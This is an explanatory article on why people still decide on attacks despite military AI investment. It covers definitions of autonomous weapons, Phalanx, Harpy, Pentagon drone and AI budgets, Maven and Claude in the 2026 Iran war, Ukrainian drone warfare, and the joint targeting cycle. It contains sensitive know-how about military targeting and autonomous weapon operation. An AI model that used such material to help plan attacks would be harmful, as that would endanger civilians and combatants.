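# Why people still control the use of force in war despite heavy investment in military AI

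## What human control over the use of force means

Human control over the use of force is a person's practical ability to decide on an attack, limit it or stop it. Armed forces have for centuries used weapons that go off by themselves, and they now spend heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) that finds targets, steers drones and drafts plans. By most accounts, people still choose or approve the great majority of attacks. Experts disagree about how true that is, why it is so and whether it will last. A fair part of the disagreement arises because governments, engineers and campaigners use "autonomous", "in the loop" and "control" to mean different things.

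### What makes a weapon autonomous

Two definitions of an autonomous weapon come up often, and they agree on the essentials. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive known as 3000.09, defines it as a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same words and, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), also describes how such a weapon works. A person switches it on, and it then strikes when sensor readings such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal match a "target profile". *Target profiles* (2020), by the disarmament group Article 36, defines such a profile as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force.

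So the user of an autonomous weapon does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, when, or where. The weapon does not need any AI, since a pressure plate wired to a charge fits the Red Cross definition.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is. Its pilot may be on another continent but still watches the video, picks the target and fires. An autopilot does not change this, because the ICRC's definition covers only autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, not in navigation.

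Terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight, is harder to classify. It often takes over after jamming has cut the radio link to the operator. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a small drone that crashes into its target, worked this way, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). An operator flew the drone and chose the target, and the software could continue the pursuit if the connection dropped. During that final dive, nobody may be able to call the weapon back. It still counts as "semi-autonomous" under the US directive, and the ICRC likewise excludes weapons that lock on to a target someone has already picked from its definition of autonomous weapons. Both definitions depend on who chose the particular target, not on whether anyone is still connected at the moment of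 impact.

That test is harder to apply when the operator picks a group of targets. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack "a particular formation of enemy tanks" but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, the directive doesn't make clear whether a person has still selected the targets.

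Governments have been working on a common definition at the United Nations, in a group of experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the group dropped "identify" from the phrase "identify, select and engage" in May 2025 and restored it that December. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and the text keeps all three verbs. Shortly before adoption, the chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. The chair also made much the same distinction as the Americans between a group of targets that people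 have picked and a category within which the machine picks the targets.

All these definitions leave out decision-support systems, meaning software that analyses information or recommends targets and plans to people but does not itself fire. An army could therefore let software shape nearly every strike in a war without fielding an autonomous weapon. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that such tools date from the 1970s. Early ones ran on hand-built decision trees, while newer ones learn from data. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors and social media posts, uses computer vision to detect and track vehicles, and answers questions typed in plain English. Other tools generate and rank courses of action for a commander. Wood and colleagues want people to stop arguing about "military AI" in general, because an objection to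 one kind of system often does not apply to another. They have a point, since the worry about decision support is that people will accept its output without enough checking (automation bias), whereas with an autonomous weapon it is that nobody will see the output before the weapon explodes.

### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists and scholars more often sort weapons by where a person stands in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing.

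With a person in the loop, someone must approve each attack. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can find and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to strike. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks unless someone stops it. The Phalanx gun, which defends warships against missiles, works this way in automatic mode while a sailor watches. With a person out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or watches it. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it.

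These labels are useful but have no agreed legal meaning. The glossary of the US directive instead uses the terms semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons, and Just Security matches the two vocabularies only roughly. The labels also do not correspond neatly to the definitions above. Phalanx, for example, has a person on the loop but is still an autonomous weapon, because it can select targets and fire without further input.

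The bigger problem is that a loop label describes how a unit uses a weapon, so the same hardware can move between labels. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop" and reportedly fields it with an operator in the loop, and the weapon could plausibly run with neither. This makes arguments about past attacks hard to settle. A 2021 UN report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters without any data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions.

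Officials also use the terms broadly. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text describes "human in the loop" as a system "in which a human initiates actions". This is much looser than requiring a human to approve each attack, since a crew that launches a Harpy also initiates an action.

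### Control or judgement

Human judgement is a person's weighing of aims, law and consequences when deciding whether to use force. It usually, but not always, goes together with control. An officer who studies an area carefully and rules out civilian radars before sending in a Harpy has used judgement, but gives up control at launch. An operator who approves one software recommendation after another has control but may be using very little judgement.

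The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require constant human control of a weapon, and American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. At the UN talks in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a campaign group's account. Varella reports that some delegations object to "control" because the word does not appear in the existing law of war. Pakistan replied that safeguards should be judged by whether they address the problem, regardless of where the word comes from.

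The choice between "control" and "judgement" reflects a disagreement about timing. "Control" suggests that someone can still intervene, whereas a person can finish exercising judgement before launch. An essay for the Hoover Institution points out that a shooter loses control of a bullet once the trigger is pulled, and argues that people should look for control of autonomous weapons across the system's whole life, including design, testing and training. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues instead that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control in use. The bullet comparison is limited because the shooter has at least chosen the target.

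The diplomats settled on both words. ThePrint reported that a draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Under the September text, control and human judgement are needed, and people may exercise the control directly or indirectly, before or during the weapon's use. Türkiye immediately stated for the record that it understands these words to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control at every phase. A government can therefore accept "control" in this text and take it to mean roughly what Washington means by "judgement".

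### Machines that already fire by themselves

Weapons had autonomous functions long before the current excitement about AI. In 1945, the US Navy used a radar-guided glide bomb that homed in on ships, and CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, counts eight decades of American weapons with autonomous functions. Most of these weapons pursue a target, or a cluster of targets, that a person has chosen. A smaller group can select targets without a person, and armed forces have used such weapons for a long time.

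Mines are the oldest example of an autonomous weapon. Whoever lays a mine decides where and when to lay it, and the choice of fuse roughly determines what will set it off. No one makes any further decisions after that. Armies accepted this because a minefield can hold ground without soldiers standing on it. Under the convention's rules on mines, several duties that normally govern attacks apply when a mine is laid, because that is the last point at which a person is involved. The ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and notes that forces used them far less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, with humanitarian consequences that led to a treaty ban on anti-personnel mines. The US directive excludes mines from its scope, so its definition differs from the ICRC's on this point.

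Ship defence guns won acceptance for a different reason. A crew may have only seconds to deal with an incoming missile, too little time for a person to approve each burst. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun whose design dates from the 1970s, engages incoming objects that meet criteria the crew has set. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can cancel an engagement, and the gun defends only the ship that carries it. Its targets are usually missiles with nobody inside. By 2015 at least 30 countries had similar defensive systems with supervised automatic modes. The US directive exempts these systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass, as long as they defend against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment, not people.

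Missile defence batteries, such as Israel's Iron Dome, apply the same idea to a town or a base. People decide where the battery stands, what it protects, which kinds of incoming object it may engage and how much to leave to the software. Speed is again one reason for automation, and another is that a salvo can contain more rockets than a crew can sort through. But air defence operators have gradually moved from active control to passive supervision, and specialists in how people work with machines consider the remaining role both too small and too hard.

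Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is the more interesting precedent because it is an offensive weapon. Its users don't need to know where any target is. They choose the area and the moment of launch, and people decide beforehand which radar signatures go into its library and how close a match must be. The munition then orbits, compares the signals it detects with the library and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. In Sari's analysis for the Lieber Institute, people have already made the legal judgment that hostile radars are military targets, and the machine does the rest, including selecting which emitter to hit. Air forces had an obvious use for a weapon that could hunt air defences without a pilot overhead. The target also made it easier to accept, because an active air-defence radar is military by its nature and Harpy's sensors cannot target people directly.

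Samsung Techwin and Korea University began developing South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun in 2003 to take over guard duty along the 250-kilometre Demilitarized Zone, where the South faces a much larger army. The gun stays in one place, and its software treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy. It checks for a spoken access code and, if it doesn't receive one, can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a machine gun. People decide where it stands and when it is active, and they set the rule that no one may enter the zone. An operator can also override it. It is unclear whether the gun has ever been able to fire without human permission. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic firing mode, but in 2010 the manufacturer denied that the gun could fire automatically at anyone. The number deployed is secret.

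The ICRC finds that forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Ship defence guns come closest to this pattern. Harpy fits only in part, since it attacks radars without supervision. The SGR-A1 has an operator who can override it, but it targets people. The ICRC also sees forces following this pattern less closely as they develop offensive munitions and widen the range of targets.

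### Two senses of "norm"

Saying that human control is the norm can mean that people usually decide on attacks or that they are supposed to, and different evidence is relevant to each claim.

The claim that people still control the use of force describes what usually happens, so one autonomous attack does not refute it, and neither do the scattered reports of such attacks in Ukraine. It would be false if weapons that chose their own targets came to carry out a large share of the strikes on people, vehicles and buildings in a major war. That share excludes interceptions of incoming missiles, because counting them would have made the claim doubtful for decades. Autonomous attacks are hard to count because, as Anews notes, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

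A single attack, on the other hand, can breach a requirement, and whether it does depends on how strict the requirement is. Hardly anyone insists that a person approve every shot, since that would outlaw Phalanx. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons aimed at people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. That standard would allow a Harpy strike on an air-defence radar but not the release of a drone to kill whoever it finds in a wood. The draft that the ICRC was commenting on did not ban autonomous weapons aimed at people. It prohibited use where the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires, so it might permit the same drone if the user could show that only enemy soldiers were in the wood.

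A rule can survive violations that the violators deny, so the reactions of governments and manufacturers also matter. STM's denial over Libya and Samsung Techwin's over its sentry gun both suggest that it was embarrassing for a machine to kill people unprompted. Open defence of the practice would be a worse sign for the rule than a secret breach. The Pentagon's revised doctrine moves towards such a defence by stating that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". When asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

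The requirement has not become a treaty obligation either. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. But the convention works by consensus, and Anews reported that its review conference in November only gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028. Governments have not yet decided whether the result will be legally binding.

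## What the money buys and who does the fighting

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, totals about $1.5 trillion and includes more money for drones and counter-drone weapons than any earlier request. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists over $74 billion for them. A year earlier, officials had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

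### What the totals count

The $74 billion covers uncrewed machines, the means to run them and weapons for shooting such machines down, whether or not the machines use AI. The same was true the year before. Of the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon then labelled "autonomy", $9.4 billion was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Pilots fly many of those aircraft remotely.

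The 2027 figure includes $20.6 billion for existing programmes, including the MQ-25, a drone that refuels other aircraft, and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone wingman for piloted fighters. The remaining $53.6 billion is for an initiative called Drone Dominance. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that this sum covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and upkeep. The sum would exceed the entire military budget of Ukraine, South Korea or Israel, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026).

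Neither part includes the largest item that is plainly AI, a separate $46 billion for computing. American spending on "military AI" could therefore be $46 billion, $74 billion or well over $100 billion, depending on what a writer counts.

The Pentagon also doesn't have most of this money. It put the $53.6 billion and the $46 billion into a $350 billion package for Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee called that plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The committee's own bill gave $1 billion to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon office that was to receive the Drone Dominance money, and $1.4 billion to a counter-drone task force.

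Senators proposed somewhat more money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill its Republican majority released in November, lists $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the DAWG. These figures are far below $53.6 billion, though they probably leave out drones that the bills fund through the ordinary programmes of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and so understate the total.

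The rest depends on a reconciliation bill that looks unlikely to pass. In the summer the House passed a blueprint for one with $60 billion for defence, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Democrats then won both chambers in November. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has kept asking for the full $350 billion. Without it, "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast", the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

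Military AI spending is hard to compare across countries. China's published defence budget has no line for AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used purchasing records that Chinese military units had put online to estimate that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old, misses secret contracts and leaves out most drones, so it isn't comparable with the American $74 billion. Ukraine's figure is clearer, but it covers hardware, most of which needs a pilot. The country set aside $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of one-way attack drones, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication.

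### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, which was meant to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose, across air, land and sea, within two years, mainly with a war against China in mind. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a series of test failures (DroneXL, 2026). Replicator was the flagship programme for autonomous systems, but part of its money went to the Switchblade 600, whose operator picks the target. This was the first weapon that officials publicly named under the programme.

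The DAWG took over from Replicator in late 2025. It is part of US Special Operations Command, where it tests autonomous systems with commandos. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The 2027 request would raise that to $54.6 billion, of which only $1 billion is in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, described the group as a "pathfinder" that works with companies on "orchestration tools for autonomy", meaning software that coordinates many machines at once.

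On 30 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum creating Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Its leaders are Owen West, who headed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Their office recommends where to spend on unmanned systems, works with the military services on staffing and tests a faster way of buying, according to the National Law Review. The services keep most of the money and do most of the buying.

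In a 19 October letter reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance "will determine which systems scale, and which are cut". Replicator's goal was to deliver a set number of drones, while the test for systems in Project Agincourt is supposed to be whether commanders can use them in combat.

The command does not exist yet. The president can create it without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate defence policy bill would authorise a similar command under another name. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is currently due to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command is due to reach an initial working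 capability by 1 October 2027.

The approved mission statement in that memo is more modest than the command's name. It mentions "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive things with cheap ones, but not weapons that choose their own targets. Hegseth has also ordered new career paths in robotics for service members, which suggests the aim is not to do without them. But in its follow-up order, the Army asks for "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028. "Fires" is the military word for artillery and missiles, so the phrase could mean anything from a launcher that drives itself to one that picks what to hit.

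### How Maven works

Project Maven, the AI system that has mattered most in American combat so far, doesn't fire weapons. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to search drone video with image-recognition software, because it was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, gives the same reason in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026), saying that his staff were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor".

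Palantir, an American data-analysis company, makes the current version, the Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and more than 150 other feeds, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Algorithms search this material and flag possible targets. The system gives planners a list with coordinates and a suggested order of priority, and the planners decide what to strike. Crews and commanders carry out the attack with ordinary aircraft and missiles. Afterwards the software helps assess the damage and summarises new intelligence, which feeds into the next list.

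Language models arrived late. The Pentagon began adding Anthropic's Claude in late 2024, according to *Washington Post* reporting relayed by Mail.ru's *WP*, and used it to identify possible targets, track supplies and summarise field intelligence. By mid-2025 more than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*.

Accounts differ on how much of the targeting Claude does. Jon Lindsay, a Georgia Tech scholar and former naval intelligence officer, writes in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that Maven's algorithms find possible targets and Claude helps planners sort and prioritize them. According to Soha's *Quân đội Mỹ sử dụng Claude AI trong chiến dịch Iran*, a Vietnamese summary of the *Post*'s reporting, Claude also suggests targets. In both accounts, Claude is a decision-support system because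 people choose from what it offers.

Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The company refused to lift those limits, and hours before the Iran war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The armed forces used Claude in the war anyway because they depended on it too heavily to drop it mid-campaign, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian digest of American press reports.

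Maven costs little compared with the drone budget. Palantir's first contract for the system, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, as DefenseScoop (2026) reports. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The 2027 request includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access to it, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

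### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration quoted by Schogol that AI helped American forces attack 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, with slightly more munitions than targets. The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of roughly 430 a day, less than half the first day's rate.

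It is hard to say how much Maven contributed to this. The *Post*'s sources said that Maven and Claude had proposed hundreds of targets, while NDTV reported more than 1,000 strike options on the first day. Neither figure shows how many proposals became strikes, or how many of the same targets human planners would have listed without help. Georgia Tech's page illustrates AI target-finding with a photograph of an Iranian airfield, but American planners could surely have found the airfield on their own. AI probably helps more with the work that comes after finding a target, such as confirming its coordinates, ranking it and keeping the list up to date as the bombing goes on.

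The often-repeated claim that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 needs care. Money.bg says this describes the Iran campaign, but Republic World traces it to earlier exercises, in which 20 soldiers completed tasks that had occupied 2,000 people during the Iraq war that began in 2003. An exercise has no real enemy or civilians, so the reduction in staff could be much smaller in a war. Even if the figure is right, it applies only to the staff who prepare targets. The Navy still needed sailors to load bombs and pilots to fly strike aircraft off its carriers.

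By every public account, people approved and carried out these strikes, including the one that hit a girls' school in Minab. Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said the AI tools help soldiers make "smarter decisions faster". Despite this speed, the war was still going on nearly nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

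### Who flies Ukraine's drones

Ukraine is the better test because drones do most of the destroying there. Ukrainian officials cited by The Cipher Brief say drones accounted for more than 80 percent of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. That figure may be somewhat high, because an attack drone usually films its own approach, which makes a hit easier to claim and confirm than one by an artillery shell. But nobody seriously doubts that drones have become the main weapon on that front.

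Most of those drones have a person at the controls. The Cipher Brief's article finds that full autonomy "remains rare" in Ukraine and that most systems keep an operator in or on the loop. The software mainly handles terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance. Exceptions include a few drones that reportedly choose their own targets and the Octopus, an interceptor designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. There is no public count of strikes by type of control, so a more exact figure than "most" isn't available.

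Each piloted one-way drone needs an operator's attention until it hits something. Ukraine's purchases give a rough idea of the labour involved. The cheapest attack drones cost about $400, so $2.8 billion would buy at most seven million of them, or some 19,000 for each day of the year. If a crew can fly ten a day, which is only a guess, Ukraine would need about 1,900 crews working every day to use them all. A crew is often two or three people, and crews also have to rest, move and train replacements. The budget surely bought fewer drones, since many models cost more, but a drone force on this scale plainly needs thousands of people and perhaps tens of thousands.

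Drone operators are also in danger. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has hunted Ukrainian operators since 2024, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its operators in a week. Russia would gain little by hunting operators if the drones could fight without them. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to move operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous.

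Ground robots also take fire in place of soldiers, who still make the decisions. In late 2025, armed Ukrainian robots held front-line positions for 45 days without infantry beside them, which officials called a first. Soldiers steered them from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours.

### Sorting the money

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives the clearest public breakdown of the American request. It divides $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" by purpose, so the last column below is an interpretation.

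| Item | Request ($ billion) | Relation to the decision to attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing | 46.0 | Mostly informs people; could also train software for weapons |
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | Carries out attacks and other missions; who picks the target is unstated |
| Counter-drone defences | 14.4 | Protects sites, mainly by stopping other machines |
| Logistics for unmanned systems | 13.5 | None directly |
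| Software for machines to work together | 4.5 | Could support either human or machine target selection |
| Training, exercises and operators | 4.3 | Supplies the people who use the systems |
| Classified "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 | Unknown |
| Projects in intelligence, cyber operations, manufacturing and upkeep | 0.5 | Mostly informs people |

No line in the table is specifically for weapons that choose their own targets, but some of the money may still go to them. If every unmanned system the Pentagon bought, all the teamwork software and the whole classified item were for such weapons, they would come to about $24 billion, or 23 percent of the total. Adding the entire $20.6 billion of other drone programmes raises the share to 36 percent of a larger total, but this wrongly counts a refuelling aircraft as such a weapon. The true share is probably far lower, because the purchases include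 surface vessels, submersibles and ground vehicles as well as attack drones, and the Pentagon is also requesting operators for them.

Machines are most likely to fire by themselves in large numbers in counter-drone defence, because a swarm leaves people little time to approve each shot. But shooting down a drone is much closer to what Phalanx has done for decades than to choosing which people or buildings to attack.

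How the money is spent explains much of why people still control the use of force. An army that spends $46 billion on data centres and nearly $18 billion on logistics and training has not tried to replace the people who decide on attacks. In Iran, the software gave planners more targets to choose from, and in Ukraine, cheap drones gave operators more ways to hit targets. Both probably increased the number of attacks that people decide on.

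The budget shows what armed forces have chosen to buy but doesn't explain why they chose it. The same computing power could summarise intelligence this year and train target-selection software the next. Harpy is over thirty years old, so armed forces have had plenty of time to put weapons like it at the centre of their plans. They have mostly paid for better information and for machines that people steer instead.

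## How human judgement is built into military decisions

All the American military services choose what to attack through a shared procedure called the joint targeting cycle. The Pentagon revised the manual for it in April 2026, but the latest public edition dates from 2018, as NDTV notes. That edition sets out six steps. A real campaign is less orderly than the diagrams, because staff officers have hundreds of targets at different steps at the same time.

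### Six steps to a planned strike

Suppose enemy drones keep hitting a port that American forces use. Analysts suspect that workers assemble the drones in a three-storey building beside a block of flats.

The cycle begins with the commander's aim, before anyone proposes bombing that building. Under instructions from the president and the defense secretary, the head of the joint force decides what the campaign should achieve (here, a port that ships can use) and tells the staff which kinds of target matter most. The same chain of command issues the rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and against whom a force may fire. These might permit strikes on weapons workshops but require Washington's approval for anything near a dam. Planning software can draft options for reaching the aim, but it is little help in deciding how much risk the port is worth.

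In the next step, target development, analysts work out what the building is for, who uses it, exactly where it stands and whether destroying it would reduce the drone attacks. Other intelligence staff check their evidence. The commander's staff, with a lawyer, then confirm that the target serves the aim and that the law of war and the rules of engagement allow an attack. They also check it against a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and mosques.

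Maven is used mostly at this step, and an error here is hard to catch because everyone afterwards relies on the same file. The Americans who struck the girls' school in Minab reportedly had outdated data that labelled it a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Some targeting experts want more automation at this step. NDTV reports that one of their ideas is to check each target automatically against public sites such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This seems worthwhile, since a false alarm would take an analyst a few minutes to review.

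Specialists then match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. The American method has five levels. Staff start by checking whether anything civilian is within range of the weapon's effects, and if so they try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or a different angle. If civilians are still at risk, they estimate casualties from tables of how many people each type of building usually holds by day and by night. Computers have modelled blast for decades, so this step was partly automated long before the current AI boom. But the tables don't account for recent changes, such as a family moving into the workshop's ground floor last week.

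In the fourth step, the commander or an officer with delegated authority approves the target and assigns a force to attack it. The lawyer advises but doesn't decide. If the staff expect many civilian casualties, the decision usually goes to someone more senior. In this example, the estimate doesn't settle the matter, because a night attack would spare the workers but catch the neighbours at home, and a daytime attack would do the reverse. Software can calculate the expected casualties for both attacks and suggest which aircraft to send, but somebody still has to weigh those casualties against the value of the port, as the law requires.

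The aircrew then plan and fly the mission. They confirm the right building, and they can call off the attack if, say, a school bus stops outside. Navigation and guidance software does much of the flying, and a satellite-guided bomb steers itself to its coordinates after release.

After a strike, analysts assess the results and recommend whether to strike again. Image software is good at comparing a roof before and after, but the commander cares more about whether the drone attacks on the port have decreased.

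Several people consider a building, usually over days, before a bomb hits it. Many of the targets that American forces hit on the first day of the war in Iran had probably gone through most of these steps beforehand, which makes the pace of that day's strikes a little less surprising.

### When there is less time

Now suppose a surveillance drone spots a truck carrying a launcher for the same attack drones. The truck has just left a barn and will reach a town in 15 minutes. Nobody can complete the whole cycle in that time. Doctrine has a shorter sequence for such cases: find the target, fix its position, track it, decide whether to attack it, attack it and assess the result.

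This works only because the commander has already set some general rules. Launchers are a priority, a named officer may approve strikes on them, that officer must be reasonably certain what the vehicle is, and a strike likely to kill more than a set number of civilians needs approval from a higher authority. The officer applies those rules to this truck, with a lawyer present or on the phone. Software can pick the truck out of the video, track it under trees and find the nearest armed aircraft. The officer has to judge whether the people beside the road are soldiers and whether to fire before the truck reaches the first houses.

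Small-drone units in Ukraine work in a similar but less formal way. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike as involving three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

A person's approval doesn't guarantee a good decision. In August 2021, American officers in Kabul used a drone to watch a white car for about eight hours, concluded that its driver was planning a bombing, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

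A missile approaching a ship leaves far less time. One that skims the waves stays below the ship's radar horizon until it is perhaps 28 kilometres away. At just under the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about 90 seconds. A missile three times as fast takes about 30. In that time the crew must detect the missile, identify it, fire, and perhaps fire again. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun in the Red Sea against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile, roughly five seconds of flight from the ship.

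The captain has to do most of the judging hours before the gun fires. He or she considers how likely an attack is in these waters, what speed, height and heading should count as hostile, where airliners fly, and whether the system should wait for a person to press a button. These decisions become settings that the system applies to whatever appears. A sailor can still stop it if there is time. The captain has considered the general risk of shooting down an airliner, but nobody weighs the facts about the particular object at length before firing.

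When people have less time, they make the decision earlier and in more general terms. For the building, they decide on one target that they have studied. The officer decides on one truck by applying rules written earlier, and the captain decides on a description that many objects could fit.

The enemy sets the deadline when a missile is heading for the ship, and to some extent with the truck, but the workshop would still be there next week. Commanders who hurry through a list of buildings have usually chosen that pace themselves, perhaps for a good reason such as surprise. The need to let a machine fire at a missile is therefore a poor argument for giving people less time to study buildings.

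### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Targeting doctrine governs attacks, while the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs the weapons and how units may use them. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate".

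The rest of the text gives that phrase some content. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its users intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Operators need training, clear information on what the weapon is doing and a clear way to switch its functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The stated purpose is to make "unintended engagements" less likely, meaning attacks on people or things the users did not mean to hit. The Department of Defense explains in the glossary that this means reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still doing the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

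The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. A munition like Harpy could meet its standard if it kept to a set area and time. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive doesn't contain that phrase, and a good part of it sets out how to approve weapons that can attack with no one in the loop.

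That procedure is a senior review, which takes place twice. Before formal development begins, the Pentagon's policy chief, its technology chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must all approve the weapon. They check that testing is planned and that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to bystanders. Before units receive the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the acquisition chief replaces the technology chief. By then, tests must have shown that the weapon works in realistic conditions, that trained people can exercise judgement with it and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

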